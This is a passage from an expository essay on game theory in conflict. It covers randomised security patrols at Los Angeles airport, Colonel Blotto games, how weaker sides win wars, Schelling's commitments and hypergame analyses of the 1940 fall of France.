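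The calculation assumes that the user drew the key at random, which is not true of a password based on a pet's name, and that the encryption leaves no quicker route to the key than trying the possibilities one at a time. Nobody has proved the second assumption for most of the encryption in everyday use, and confidence in it rests on the failure of many experts to find such a route. Grover's algorithm, a faster search procedure for quantum computers, needs only about √n steps to search n possibilities, which reduces 2¹²⁸ to 2⁶⁴. Nobody has built a machine that could run it on this scale, and doubling the length of the key restores the margin. But the algorithm is an example of a capability that changes k without any luck in guessing.

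Because guessing a good key is hopeless, attackers usually get around the encryption. They may steal a key from the device that stores it or persuade someone to hand it over, both of which count as observation in the terms used here. Or they may read the message on the recipient's screen after the recipient's software has decrypted it, in which case the key no longer matters. The arithmetic of 2¹²⁸ is still correct in these cases, but it only covers guessing.

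### Randomised patrols at Los Angeles airport

Security forces face a version of the hiding problem as the searcher. They can't watch every target, and an attacker can study where they go. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) traces the mathematics of such problems to a hide-and-seek game that von Neumann analysed. The best-known application of this mathematics is ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), a program that the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using in August 2007. It chooses when and where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with dogs.

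The police needed it partly because their schedules had been predictable. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that officers had staffed one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day and followed a fixed, repeating sequence. The police described some random variation in this sequence, but *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) found clear patterns in the old schedules. For example, no checkpoint ever appeared in the same place two days running.

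ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other learns of it before choosing. The police commit to a mix, and the model assumes the attacker has watched long enough to know its probabilities, but not what will be drawn on a given day. Publicity does the police no harm, for the same reason that it does no harm to a player who announces a mix in rock-paper-scissors.

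The calculation starts from four numbers for each target, which are the payoffs to the police and the attacker when an attack meets a patrol and when it does not. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the police receive 5 if the attack meets a patrol and −20 if it does not, while the attacker receives −10 or 30. Suppose there is also a less valuable target, and the police have one patrol to divide between the two.

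| | Police, if patrolled | Police, if not | Attacker, if patrolled | Attacker, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | 5 | −20 | −10 | 30 |
| Lesser target | 5 | −5 | −10 | 10 |

If the patrol tosses a fair coin, an attack on the main target averages ½ × (−10) + ½ × 30 = 10 for the attacker, and an attack on the lesser one averages 0. The attacker chooses the main target, and the police average ½ × 5 + ½ × (−20) = −7½. The police do better by moving the patrol towards the main target until the attacker has no preference, which happens when the patrol is there two thirds of the time. Either attack then averages 3⅓ for the attacker, while the police average −3⅓ if the attacker chooses the main target and −1⅔ if the attacker chooses the lesser one. The method assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the police, since a tiny further shift of the patrol would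 give the attacker a reason to do so.

The real program, ARMOR, solves the same kind of problem with more targets and several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and an estimated probability. The largest game that Pita, Jain and colleagues constructed in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* had 784 possible deployments of dog teams, against eight actions for each type of attacker. ARMOR looks for the mix that gives the police the best average result when each type of attacker makes its best response, then draws a schedule at random from that mix. With two checkpoints for three roads, it might choose roads A and B with probability 70% and each of the other two pairs with probability 15%. Officers can require or forbid a checkpoint at a given place and time, and the program warns them if they interfere with the mix too much.

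Both models give the attacker few options. In the checkpoint model, an attacker uses one of the inbound roads or does not attack, and in the dog-patrol model, an attacker strikes one terminal or none. Airport security experts supply the payoffs, based on the chance of catching an attacker on a given road, the damage an attack there could do and the type of attacker. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) adds that the experts ultimately tied these values to the number of lives at risk. The experts had to estimate the attackers' payoffs as well, since nobody could ask the attackers. Outside researchers can't easily check the figures because, according to *GUARD* (2025), they have little access to the target values in real security games.

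These estimates matter more than they would in a zero-sum game. The airport game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker may value the publicity even if caught. The minimax guarantee holds whatever the opponent wants, but the average that ARMOR predicts for the police depends on estimating the attacker's preferences correctly. In the example above, the police expect −1⅔ because they think the attacker will choose the lesser target. If the attacker cares a little more about the main target than the experts supposed, he will attack that one instead, and the police will average −3⅓.

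Evaluations of ARMOR have been favourable, within limits that the researchers describe. In simulations based on the airport's dog patrols, Jain and colleagues compared its schedules with a uniform mix, which gave every terminal the same chance of a patrol. Six dog teams following the uniform mix gave the police an average payoff of −1.47, while three teams following ARMOR's mix gave them 1.11. ARMOR also did better than imitations of the old police schedules against a simulated attacker who looked for simple patterns. But both comparisons use the payoffs in the model from which ARMOR computed its mix, and they assume that the attacker picks from the options in that model.

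Taylor and colleagues describe a laboratory game that tested some of the assumptions about behaviour. Pirates guarded their gold, and paid volunteers chose where to attack. ARMOR's mix did better than the uniform one in every condition, from volunteers who could observe nothing of the defence to those who knew its exact probabilities. Against some volunteers, newer strategies that exploited human mistakes did better still. The researchers also tested how much the payoffs matter. When they quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, the strategy stayed the same with one or three checkpoints and changed slightly with two. But they warn that arbitrary changes in the payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily.

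The record from the airport is harder to interpret. Checkpoints detected 4 drug offences in the fifteen months before ARMOR and 30 in 2008, its first full year. But the police had meanwhile received a larger budget and begun to run several checkpoints at once, so the rise can't be credited to randomising alone. Pita and colleagues say the arrests at the new checkpoints did not come from a controlled experiment. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) explains that controlled field tests against real attackers were not feasible in counter-terrorism, so researchers later ran their largest field evaluation on the Los Angeles Metro instead. Attacks on airports are also too rare for their number to show whether the program worked. According to *AI for Social Impact*, the police kept the program for another ten years after their own internal evaluations, which may be the best evidence that people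 who knew the airport found it useful.

ARMOR was built to stop attackers from predicting where checkpoints would be, but a checkpoint is easy to see once it is in place. Under the old practice, an attacker who drove past in the morning knew which roads would be open until evening. ARMOR also moves checkpoints during the day, so what an attacker sees goes out of date sooner.

The program protects less against an attacker who doesn't need to know where the patrol is. In its model, each attack has a single target. A group that struck both targets in the example at once would be sure to find one of them without a patrol, whatever the probabilities, much as a searcher who can check all ten places is sure to find the hider. Analysts who thought of combined attacks could add them to the model, which would change the best mix. Taylor and colleagues cite an argument by the risk analyst Vicki Bier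 and her co-authors that static models may overstate how well a policy protects, because they don't account for an attacker's options for getting around it.

Nobody has measured how many attacks ARMOR deterred, since that would require counting attacks that didn't happen. Taylor and colleagues suggest studying deterrence by giving the modelled attacker targets besides the airport. They would count an attacker who goes elsewhere as a success for ARMOR, because it was meant to protect one airport.

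## Moving the contest elsewhere or changing its payoffs

An attacker who finds the airport too well guarded may instead attack a railway station, which ARMOR's mixed strategy does not cover. This is a change of arena, in which one player moves the contest to a place or kind of activity that the opponent's model left out. A change of payoffs keeps the listed actions but makes some of them yield more or less, as when a government raises the penalty for a crime.

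A small change in payoffs does only limited harm to a minimax guarantee. If no payoff in the table falls by more than d, a mix that guaranteed an average of v still guarantees at least v − d, because it averages payoffs that have each fallen by at most d. Suppose that one player in rock-paper-scissors now loses 2 points instead of 1 when beaten by rock, and the opponent gains the extra point. An opponent who always shows rock then wins an average of ⅓ point per round against the uniform mix. A player who knows about the new penalty can reduce the average loss to 1/12 point by showing rock 4/12, paper 5/12 and scissors 3/12 of the time.

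Either side of a conflict might try to change the arena or the payoffs. In most research on the question, a weak side is one with fewer soldiers or less money than its opponent. Such a side may still be the more capable one.

### Colonel Blotto with added battlefields

In 1921 Borel, who introduced mixed strategies, described a game about dividing forces, now known as the Colonel Blotto game. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) sets out its rules. Two players each divide a fixed amount of force among several battlefields without seeing the other's division. The larger force on each field always wins it. Each player wants to win as many fields as possible, and unused force is worth nothing.

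Suppose the stronger side has 100 units of force and the weaker side has 20, all fields are equally valuable, and the stronger side wins ties. With three fields, the stronger side can put 33⅓ units on each, so the weaker side cannot win any of them. The same is true with five fields, because an even division still puts 20 units on each. With six, an even division puts only 16⅔ units on each, and a weaker side that expects this can win a field by sending 17 units there. Both sides therefore have to divide their forces at random when there are six fields.

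Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, restates with corrections a theorem from his 2006 solution of the game. If the weaker side has a fraction f of the stronger side's forces and there are n fields, its average share of the prize under best play is 2/n − 2/(n²f), provided that f is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n. When f is above 2/n, its share is f/2, whatever the number of fields. In the example f is 1/5, which gives these figures:

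| Fields | Stronger side's force per field if divided evenly | Fields the weaker side wins on average | Weaker side's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 16.7 | 0.33 | 5.6% |
| 8 | 12.5 | 0.75 | 9.4% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 10% |

With ten fields, the stronger side's best strategy makes its force on any one field equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, while the total stays at 100. If the weaker side sends x units to a field, it wins there with probability x/20. However it divides its 20 units, these probabilities add up to 20/20 = 1, so it wins one field in ten on average. With twenty fields, the stronger side's force on each ranges from 0 to 10. The weaker side's probabilities then add up to 20/10 = 2, so it wins two fields in twenty on average, still a tenth.

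*Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) puts a stage before this game in which players can increase the number of battlefields, so adding a field becomes a move in a larger game. Only the weaker side ever adds fields, and it does so once the inequality between the two sides passes a threshold. Extra fields spread the stronger side's forces more thinly, so the weaker side outnumbers them more often on individual fields.

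Roberson's formulas suggest why there is a threshold. If the contest starts with three fields and the weaker side has more than two thirds of the stronger side's forces, its share is already f/2, and adding fields would not raise it. A much weaker side can gain from extra fields, and its gain reduces the stronger side's minimax guarantee. In the example, the stronger side can guarantee itself the whole prize on three fields but only nine tenths of it on ten, even though it knows about every field and plays perfectly.

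The stronger side would therefore like to close fields. Going from ten fields back to three would recover the lost tenth. But players in the model can only add fields, so the finding that the stronger side never adds any doesn't mean that stronger sides never try to change the arena.

Whether extra battlefields help the weaker side also depends on how reliably the larger force wins each one. The result above assumes that it always does. Kovenock and Roberson describe a variant in which each side's chance of winning a battlefield equals its share of the forces there. The weaker side in the example then expects to win 20/120, or a sixth, of the prize however many battlefields there are, so it has no reason to add more.

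Extra fields help much more if the weaker side needs to win only once. A terrorist group, for example, might be satisfied with one spectacular attack. Suppose the weaker side receives the whole prize for taking a single field. It can send all 20 of its units to one randomly chosen field, and the stronger side can put 20 or more units on at most five fields. The attack therefore succeeds at least half the time with ten fields and at least three quarters of the time with twenty.

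Better technology can undo the advantage of spreading a conflict out, because some defences don't have to be divided among battlefields. Kovenock and Roberson consider investments that strengthen every battlefield at once, such as an innovative weapons system or a command centre. In the example, a system worth 20 units of force on every field would leave the weaker side with nothing, however many fields it added.

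People seem to play the basic game roughly as the theory recommends. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), participants with fewer resources left some fields empty at random, while those with more sent some to every field, in varying amounts. The experiment tested how people divide resources among given fields, which is easier than discovering a new one.

### What happened after metal detectors

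Governments usually have to commit money and guards before they know where an attack will come. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes current models in which a government chooses its measures first and terrorists then choose their attacks. *Managing asymmetric conflict* (Dunne, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, 2006) uses a similar order in a model that applies both to guerrillas fighting a government and to new firms challenging a dominant one. The incumbent chooses its effort, and the challengers then choose how far to differ from the incumbent. Challengers with few resources can win by attacking in ways the incumbent had not prepared for, because the incumbent is locked in by its past investments.

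The best-known evidence of such a shift concerns airport metal detectors. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzed quarterly data on transnational terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It combined vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts the number of each type of attack from the earlier numbers of every type, with tests of whether the numbers changed when each of six policies took effect.

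After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats became less frequent, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and barricade missions, in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages. Fortifying embassies likewise reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations in the long run. The study found no noticeable long-term effect from the Reagan administration's tougher policy, which included two laws in 1984 and a raid on Libya in 1986.

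Metal detectors changed the payoffs by making hijacking harder and less likely to succeed. The attackers responded by switching to other kinds of attack. Enders, quoted in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, compares terrorist groups to firms that economise on scarce resources, and expects them to substitute similar attacks when one kind requires more resources. The substitutes can be worse than the attacks they replace. In a US National Science Foundation article, Sandler concludes that attacking people instead of protected facilities may have led to fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

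Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) still judged metal detectors the most successful of the four policies they compared. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website, rates airport screening as promising for reducing hijackings. Ending hijackings achieves an airport's aim, but a government responsible for airports, embassies and streets also has to count the attacks that move from one to another.

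Such studies can't easily separate a policy's effects from those of other changes at the same time, and a rise in assassinations doesn't show that the people responsible would otherwise have hijacked aircraft. Substitutes such as assassination were also already familiar in 1973, so a planner could have listed them from the start. Switching to them changed the game only for planners whose model was limited to airports.

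### How weaker sides win wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, asks whether weaker sides do better when they avoid the stronger side's way of fighting. He lists 197 wars from 1800 to 1998. He measures a side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halves the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and includes the war if the ratio is still at least five to one. Weaker sides won nearly 30% of these wars.

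Arreguín-Toft divides strategies into direct and indirect. Direct strategies aim to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, mainly by attacking its armed forces, while indirect strategies target its will to fight. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla warfare. The stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, especially by harming civilians.

When both sides used direct strategies or both used indirect ones, the stronger side won 76% of the wars. When one was direct and the other indirect, the weaker side won 63%. If strategy and outcome were unrelated, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. Wars in which the sides used opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.86 years on average compared with 2.69.

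Arreguín-Toft's explanation rests on that delay. Guerrillas change the arena by avoiding the battles in which superior forces would count most. They also change the payoffs by making the war longer and the losses heavier than the stronger side's public had expected, so a victory that once seemed worthwhile may no longer be. Guerrilla warfare also leaves families, farms and towns in the enemy's hands, so how much the weaker side suffers depends on how much restraint the enemy shows.

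North Vietnamese regular units repeatedly lost pitched battles to American forces. They responded by moving so close to American troops that the Americans couldn't use artillery or air support. North Vietnam also shifted resources to the guerrilla campaign. American forces kept their advantage in firepower but had fewer chances to use it.

Stronger sides change the terms of a war too. In the Caucasus, Murid fighters raided Russian forts and columns from mountain fortresses, using the forests of Chechnya as cover. The Russians cut down the forests until, by 1859, they could bring heavy artillery within range, and resistance soon collapsed. In Blotto game terms, they closed a battlefield, which players can't do in Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson's model.

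The 63% figure comes from only 22 wars in which, according to Arreguín-Toft's appendix, the two sides used opposite approaches. He codes 14 of them as failures for the stronger side, but he counts stalemates and unfinished wars as failures, so not all 14 were victories for the weaker side. He says in a footnote that he coded Vietnam as an opposite-approach war, but the appendix lists it as a same-approach war. Moving it would make the count 15 out of 23, or 65%, which would help his argument slightly.

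When strategies changed during a war, Arreguín-Toft classified the whole war by the last pairing of strategies, which is more debatable. He put the South African War of 1899 to 1902 in the same-approach group because it ended with British barbarism against Boer guerrillas. The British victory therefore counts in favour of his theory, although the Boers had earlier avoided direct battle against a conventional army. Arreguín-Toft argues that this method makes the test harder for his theory, since it hides failures by stronger sides that later adapted. But it also hides cases in which a weaker side changed the game and the stronger side responded effectively.

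The choice of strategy may reflect the chance of winning. In a review of the later book version, which reports similar figures, Souva (2007) points out that sides do not choose strategies at random. Terrain, technology, political institutions and leaders all affect the choice, and some of them may also affect the outcome directly. For example, a mountain range can make guerrilla warfare possible and also make the country hard to conquer by any method. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who models how rebels choose their tactics, likewise argues that empirical research should take that choice into account. Souva adds that the pooled results don't show how often guerrilla warfare fails.

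Arreguín-Toft relied on an earlier edition of the Correlates of War data, a standard catalogue of wars. In *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014) examined a later edition and concluded that more than 30% of its 95 interstate wars needed a correction to at least one important entry, such as who started the war or who won. Many of Arreguín-Toft's cases are colonial wars and revolts that their review did not cover, so its effect on his percentages is uncertain. The association he found is still reasonable evidence that weaker sides can gain by refusing the stronger side's way of fighting, but it is much weaker evidence that any given side would win by switching.

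### Commitments, threats and promises

Guerrillas lower their opponent's payoffs, but a side can also influence an opponent by lowering its own payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling called such steps strategic moves. A commitment binds a player to a later action, or lowers the player's payoff for departing from it. A threat commits the player to a harmful response if the opponent does something unwelcome, and a promise to a favourable response if the opponent cooperates.

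In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) emphasises that a threat must be credible, which is difficult when carrying it out would hurt the side making it. Suppose an intruder decides whether to advance into disputed territory, and the defender then decides whether to yield or fight. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first and the intruder's second.

| Before the commitment | Intruder holds back | Intruder advances |
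|---|---|---|
| Defender would yield | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Defender would fight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the intruder advances, the defender gets 1 by yielding and 0 by fighting. The defender may threaten to fight, but the intruder can see that the defender would be better off yielding. The intruder therefore advances and gets 3, and the defender yields and gets 1.

Now suppose the defender's government publicly stakes its honour on holding the territory, so that yielding would cost it another 2 points.

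| After the commitment | Intruder holds back | Intruder advances |
|---|---|---|
| Defender would yield | 3, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Defender would fight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The defender would now rather fight, since 0 is better than −1. The intruder can expect 0 from advancing and 1 from holding back, so it holds back. The defender receives 3 instead of 1 because it made one of its own outcomes worse, and that outcome never occurs.

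The commitment also lowers the payoff the defender can guarantee itself, from 1 (by yielding) to 0. In return, the defender gets a better result against an opponent who understands the commitment and wants to avoid a fight. If the intruder has not heard about the commitment, or is already committed to advancing, both sides get 0. Schelling notes that threats often cannot control people who don't respond to consequences in the expected way.

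Threats also depend on an implied promise. Schelling observes that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if the enemy would be spared for complying. If the defender in the example planned to attack even if the intruder held back, reducing the intruder's payoff from holding back to −1, the intruder would do better to advance and receive 0.

Promises can help both sides. A promise to play A did so in the earlier game, where gaining action B harmed the row player. The row player could make that promise credible by agreeing to forfeit 2 points for using B, because B would then yield fewer points than A in either column.

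These moves work because the players have some interests in common, such as avoiding a fight. Schelling regards pure conflict, in which interests are completely opposed, as a special case that would arise in a war of complete extermination and otherwise not even in war. In a zero-sum game, a binding commitment only removes options from the player who makes it, so it cannot raise the payoff that player can guarantee. *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) examines whether a Colonel Blotto player could gain by announcing how much force will go to one battlefield. The same reasoning rules out any gain in the two-player game with a fixed prize, but that reasoning doesn't extend to conflicts with more parties or shared interests.

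A weaker side can therefore use strategic moves without first acquiring more forces. But these moves work only if the opponent has something to lose from a fight and notices the commitment in time. A more capable opponent may understand the commitment better, which helps the threat work, but may also be quicker to make its own.

### Resources, capability and who changes the game

In the Colonel Blotto models, the weaker side has fewer forces but is no less capable, since both players know every field and choose their strategies without error. The finding that the weaker side adds battlefields is therefore about motive. A side that expects to win nothing on the existing fields has a strong reason to add more, while a side that already wins everything has no reason to change the contest.

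In the model, both players can add fields, but in real conflicts a side has to find a field where its opponent is unprepared and be able to fight there. Souva asks why only some weak states switch to a winning strategy. Arreguín-Toft's partial answer is that forces, equipment and training suited to one kind of war don't transfer easily to another, and that military organisations may resist the change. North Vietnam could switch more easily than the United States because it had separate forces trained for conventional and guerrilla warfare.

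A skilled side can also win without changing the game. Arreguín-Toft's appendix records China's war with Japan in 1894 and the Six-Day War of 1967 as failures for the stronger side. Japan and Israel won those wars, so his measure must count China and the Arab states as stronger, but population and army size do not show how well a side can use what it has. He also classifies both as wars in which the two sides used the same approach.

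An agent with few resources and great capability has the motive and means to change the game. The Blotto result does not prove that such an agent would succeed, since the two players in the model are equally capable. It also does not refute the argument that more capable opponents change games, because the side with fewer forces may be better at finding new actions. The less capable side could then have 100 units of force and be relying on a guarantee that it calculated for three fields.

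An agent with more of both has less to gain from a new arena when it is already winning. But it may still want a faster victory or one that uses fewer resources, as the Russians did in the Caucasus. It is also better able to find and defend any battlefield that the weaker side tries to add.

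## Whether every change of game is a move in a larger game

The Russians who cut down the forests of Chechnya had axes when the war began. One could say that felling trees was open to them all along, and that a model of the war without it was simply incomplete. Applied generally, this becomes an objection to the second argument:

1. Whatever a player does during a conflict was already possible for that player at the start, perhaps by way of several steps.
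2. A complete model of the conflict would therefore list it among the player's actions.
3. So nobody changes the game. Players make moves in a larger game, of which some of them have a poor description.
4. If the larger game is finite and zero-sum, the minimax theorem applies to it, and the weaker side has a mixed strategy that guarantees its value.

Much of this is right, and several earlier examples relied on it. The well became a fourth row in the table, accounting for the robot's eyesight turned three columns into 27, and Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson treated opening a battlefield as a move made before the Blotto game. Von Neumann's theorem held for the enlarged game each time, so a capable opponent doesn't refute it. But it is less clear how much protection the weaker side regains by thinking about the larger game instead.

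### Capability in the larger game

The first premise confuses two senses of "possible". Rock-paper-scissors players could always physically make the shape of a well, but a player who hasn't thought of the well can't decide to show it. That player can look for new gestures, but the search may fail. A complete model therefore has to include the search and its chance of success, which depends on the player's capability.

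Suppose that two players may each search for the well before they start. Searching costs nothing, and both players learn who has found it. The more capable player succeeds with probability a and the less capable one with probability b. If both find the well or neither does, the game that follows has a value of 0. If only one finds it, that player earns 1/9 a round. The more capable player's average is then

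a(1 − b) × 1/9 − b(1 − a) × 1/9 = (a − b)/9.

With a at 90% and b at 30%, the less capable player loses 1/15 of a point per round, even though both players know the whole larger game and play it perfectly. If they are searching for a gesture that beats all the others, the loss is a − b, or 0.6 of a point per round. As in the first argument, the value still depends only on the payoff matrix and not on how well anyone predicts, but the payoffs in the larger game now depend on how well each side finds new actions.

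The fourth premise also requires the larger game to be finite. Suppose two players each write down a whole number, and the larger number wins. Whatever mix one player chooses, the other can write a number so large that it almost always wins. Neither player can guarantee anything better than near-certain defeat, so the game has no value in the theorem's sense. A defender of the objection can reply that people have limited time and paper, so the real list of actions is always finite. But Luce and Raiffa counted ten billion plans in a game they considered exceedingly simple, and nobody could write out the list for a war.

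### Shackle's complaint

*Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) quotes a 1972 passage in which the economist G. L. S. Shackle complained that game theory gives the players knowledge of all the possibilities. He regarded surprise as the most powerful element in the art of war, and objected that it is "eliminated by the theoretical frame itself". Novelty disappears too, because each player resembles a superhuman chess player who "knows everything that can happen".

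Shackle's complaint is too broad if it covers every kind of surprise. A player who randomises can surprise an opponent in every round, and the standard theory handles this well. It leaves out surprise at something that was not on the list of possibilities. The psychologist Andrew Colman observes that in everyday interactions the rules and payoffs often change, and that players change them deliberately while the interaction is under way.

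Schipper replies that game theory can represent novelty and surprise once it allows for unawareness. The analyst writes down everything that can happen and specifies which parts each player can conceive of at each point. A player who has not thought of an action chooses as if it did not exist, but may discover it later. Schipper distinguishes such discovery, which adds a possibility the player had not conceived of, from learning in the usual sense, which rules possibilities out.

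This answers the charge that the mathematics can't describe surprise. But the analyst in the model still knows everything that can happen. The weaker side in a real conflict is one of the players and lacks the analyst's table.

### Hypergames

P. G. Bennett introduced the hypergame in 1977 to model players with different pictures of the same conflict. Each player has their own version of the game and bases their choices on it. The versions may differ in who the players are, what they can do and what they want. *Aristotle's fallacy* (Giesen and Bennett, 1979), a study of decisions in the oil shipping business, presents hypergames as a generalisation of von Neumann and Morgenstern's model. *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015), a review of the field, describes the hypergame as the larger contest that the players are actually in, even if some of them don't know it.

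Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, illustrate the idea with a rock-paper-scissors player who does not know about scissors. That player's payoff matrix is:

| | Rock | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 |

In this table, paper beats rock and ties with paper, so the player shows paper every time and is guaranteed a payoff of at least 0 against every action on the list.

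The outcome depends on whether the opponent knows that the two players have different versions of the game. In a first-level hypergame, the versions differ but neither player suspects it. The opponent assumes that both of them know all three gestures, plays the uniform mix and earns 0 on average against constant paper. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that the versions differ. An opponent who realises that the other player has never heard of scissors shows scissors and wins a point each round until the other player learns about the gesture.

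The larger game here is ordinary rock-paper-scissors, which is fair, with a value of 0. An opponent with the well is ahead even when everybody knows about it, but here the opponent has no advantage in the larger game. The player loses because the mix that would guarantee 0 includes a gesture they have not thought of. Pointing out that this mix exists does not help a player who can't work it out.

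Each player in a hypergame can still play an equilibrium strategy of their own version, and Kovach and colleagues report a theorem that every finite hypergame has at least one combination of such strategies if players may use mixed strategies. They also report that a combination which is not an equilibrium of the underlying game would not last once the misperceptions were removed. For example, constant paper against the uniform mix can look settled until someone shows scissors or notices the habit, but after that it does not protect the unaware player.

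A formal result supports the view that none of this goes beyond ordinary game theory. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) shows that any hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game. In a Bayesian game, a form that the economist John Harsanyi developed in the 1960s, players assign probabilities to what they don't know about one another. An analyst could describe the player who has not heard of scissors as one who is certain that nobody can show them. Both descriptions predict that the player will show paper every time.

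Someone who is unaware of scissors has no probability to revise, so the two descriptions are not equally accurate accounts of what the player is thinking. According to *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), Bennett made a related objection to the Bayesian approach, arguing that real players do not work out probabilities for their opponents' preferences. The translation also requires someone who already has every player's version of the game. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) calls the situation from which the players' private views may diverge the "ground truth", and a player with access to that would not need the translation.

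### The fall of France

The standard example of a hypergame is the German invasion of France in May 1940. Bennett and Malcolm Dando published an analysis of it in 1979, and Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel published another in 1984. Brumley, who wrote a computer program for analysing hypergames, reproduced Fraser and Hipel's results and printed the full rankings they were based on.

In the model, France could use its mobile forces to defend the Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications on its border with Germany, or move them north into Belgium. France believed that Germany could either attack the line or attack in the north. The next table shows the game as France saw it. The numbers are ranks, not payoffs, and 1 is the best outcome. Each cell gives France's rank first, then the rank that France attributed to Germany.

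| | Germany attacks the line | Germany attacks in the north |
|---|---|---|
| France defends the line | 1, 4 | 4, 1 |
| France moves north | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Germany prefers to attack in the north whatever France does, since it ranks 1 above 4 in the first row and 2 above 3 in the second. France should expect that attack and move north to meet it. Bennett and Dando concluded that they could not fault France's plan, given how France saw the game.

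Germany's version had a third column, for an attack through the Ardennes, an area of wooded hills between the other two routes.

| | Germany attacks the line | Germany attacks in the north | Germany attacks through the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| France defends the line | 1, 6 | 6, 2 | 4, 3 |
| France moves north | 2, 5 | 3, 4 | 5, 1 |

If France moves north, the Ardennes attack gives Germany its best outcome. Germany also knew that France's table did not include this attack, which makes the conflict a second-level hypergame. So France moved north and Germany attacked through the Ardennes, each choosing sensibly by its own table. France signed an armistice six weeks after the invasion began.

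If France had used Germany's table, it would have found no single safe plan. If France moves north, Germany prefers the Ardennes. If France expects that, it prefers to defend the line. But then Germany prefers to attack in the north, and France would rather have moved north. Fraser and Hipel's method still finds two stable outcomes, because it also counts an outcome as stable when a player who tried to improve on it would provoke a damaging reply. Germany attacks through the Ardennes in both.

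Preferences that chase each other in a circle are what mixed strategies are for, but calculating a mix requires payoffs, and the model contains only rankings. Purely as an illustration, suppose that Germany's ranks are worth from 6 points for the best outcome down to 1 for the worst, and that France loses whatever Germany gains. The French plan to move north then holds Germany to 3 points on the two routes that France considered. The Ardennes attack earns Germany 6. If France had known about it, the best French mix would have been to move north with probability ¼ and defend the line with probability ¾:

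- attack in the north: ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 5 = 4½
- attack through the Ardennes: ¼ × 6 + ¾ × 4 = 4½

On these figures, knowing the larger game would have halved the damage to France, but its guarantee would still have been a point and a half worse than it had believed. The fractions depend on the spacing between the ranks. France also had to survive a single invasion, so a good average over many would not have been enough.

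The French were probably not strictly unaware of the Ardennes route. Brumley writes that they had disregarded it because they thought such an attack infeasible, so they had at least considered it. The effect on their plan was the same as if they had never thought of it, because either way the route was left out of the calculation. But a dismissed option is much easier to bring back into the calculation. Kovach and colleagues describe a later format for hypergames, devised by Russell Vane, in which an option that a player is believed to ignore stays in the full table with a probability of zero. A planner who looks at such a table can at least check whether the probability should still be zero. Vane's format has also been applied to the fall of France.

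The historical record supports parts of the model. It was reasonable for the French to expect an attack in the north. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France*, says the first three drafts of the German plan, written between October 1939 and January 1940, put the main attack through Belgium. France's table therefore matched Germany's intentions for several months and then went out of date. Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, is harsher on the Allies. He argues that they planned against only one possible enemy course of action, which would make their working model even smaller than the one in the hypergame. He also blames the lack of a strategy aimed at victory and a poor balance of time, space and force, so the missing column can't explain the whole defeat.

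Bennett and Dando drew up their tables almost forty years after the event. Kovach and colleagues point out that past conflicts are easier to analyse because the outcome is known. An officer drawing up the same hypergame in April 1940 would have had to judge for himself whether the Ardennes belonged in it, because that could not be worked out mathematically.

### Discovering the game by playing it

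A player can also discover a missing action by being harmed by it. In Schipper's first example, a principal can do a piece of work herself or delegate it to an agent. If she delegates, the agent has three actions, but she thinks he has only two. Either of those two would leave her better off than doing the work herself, so she delegates. The agent then takes the third action, which is better for him than the other two. She receives 0 and he receives 10.

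Both players played rationally, and every method of solving such games that Schipper reviews predicts this outcome. Schipper still doesn't call it an equilibrium, because the players can't remain in it now that the principal knows about the third action. The next time, the principal does the work herself. Schipper calls the first game "self-destroying", because rational play overturned the principal's understanding of it. The second is "self-confirming", because rational play reveals nothing that contradicts either player's understanding.

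Schipper generalises this into a discovery process. At each stage, the players play a game in which they may be unaware of some actions, add what they discover to their understanding of it, and move on to the resulting game. Discovery can end in a finite game because there is only so much to discover. For every finite game of this kind, Schipper proves that some process of rational play and discovery leads to a self-confirming game, and that this game has an equilibrium in which the players could stay.

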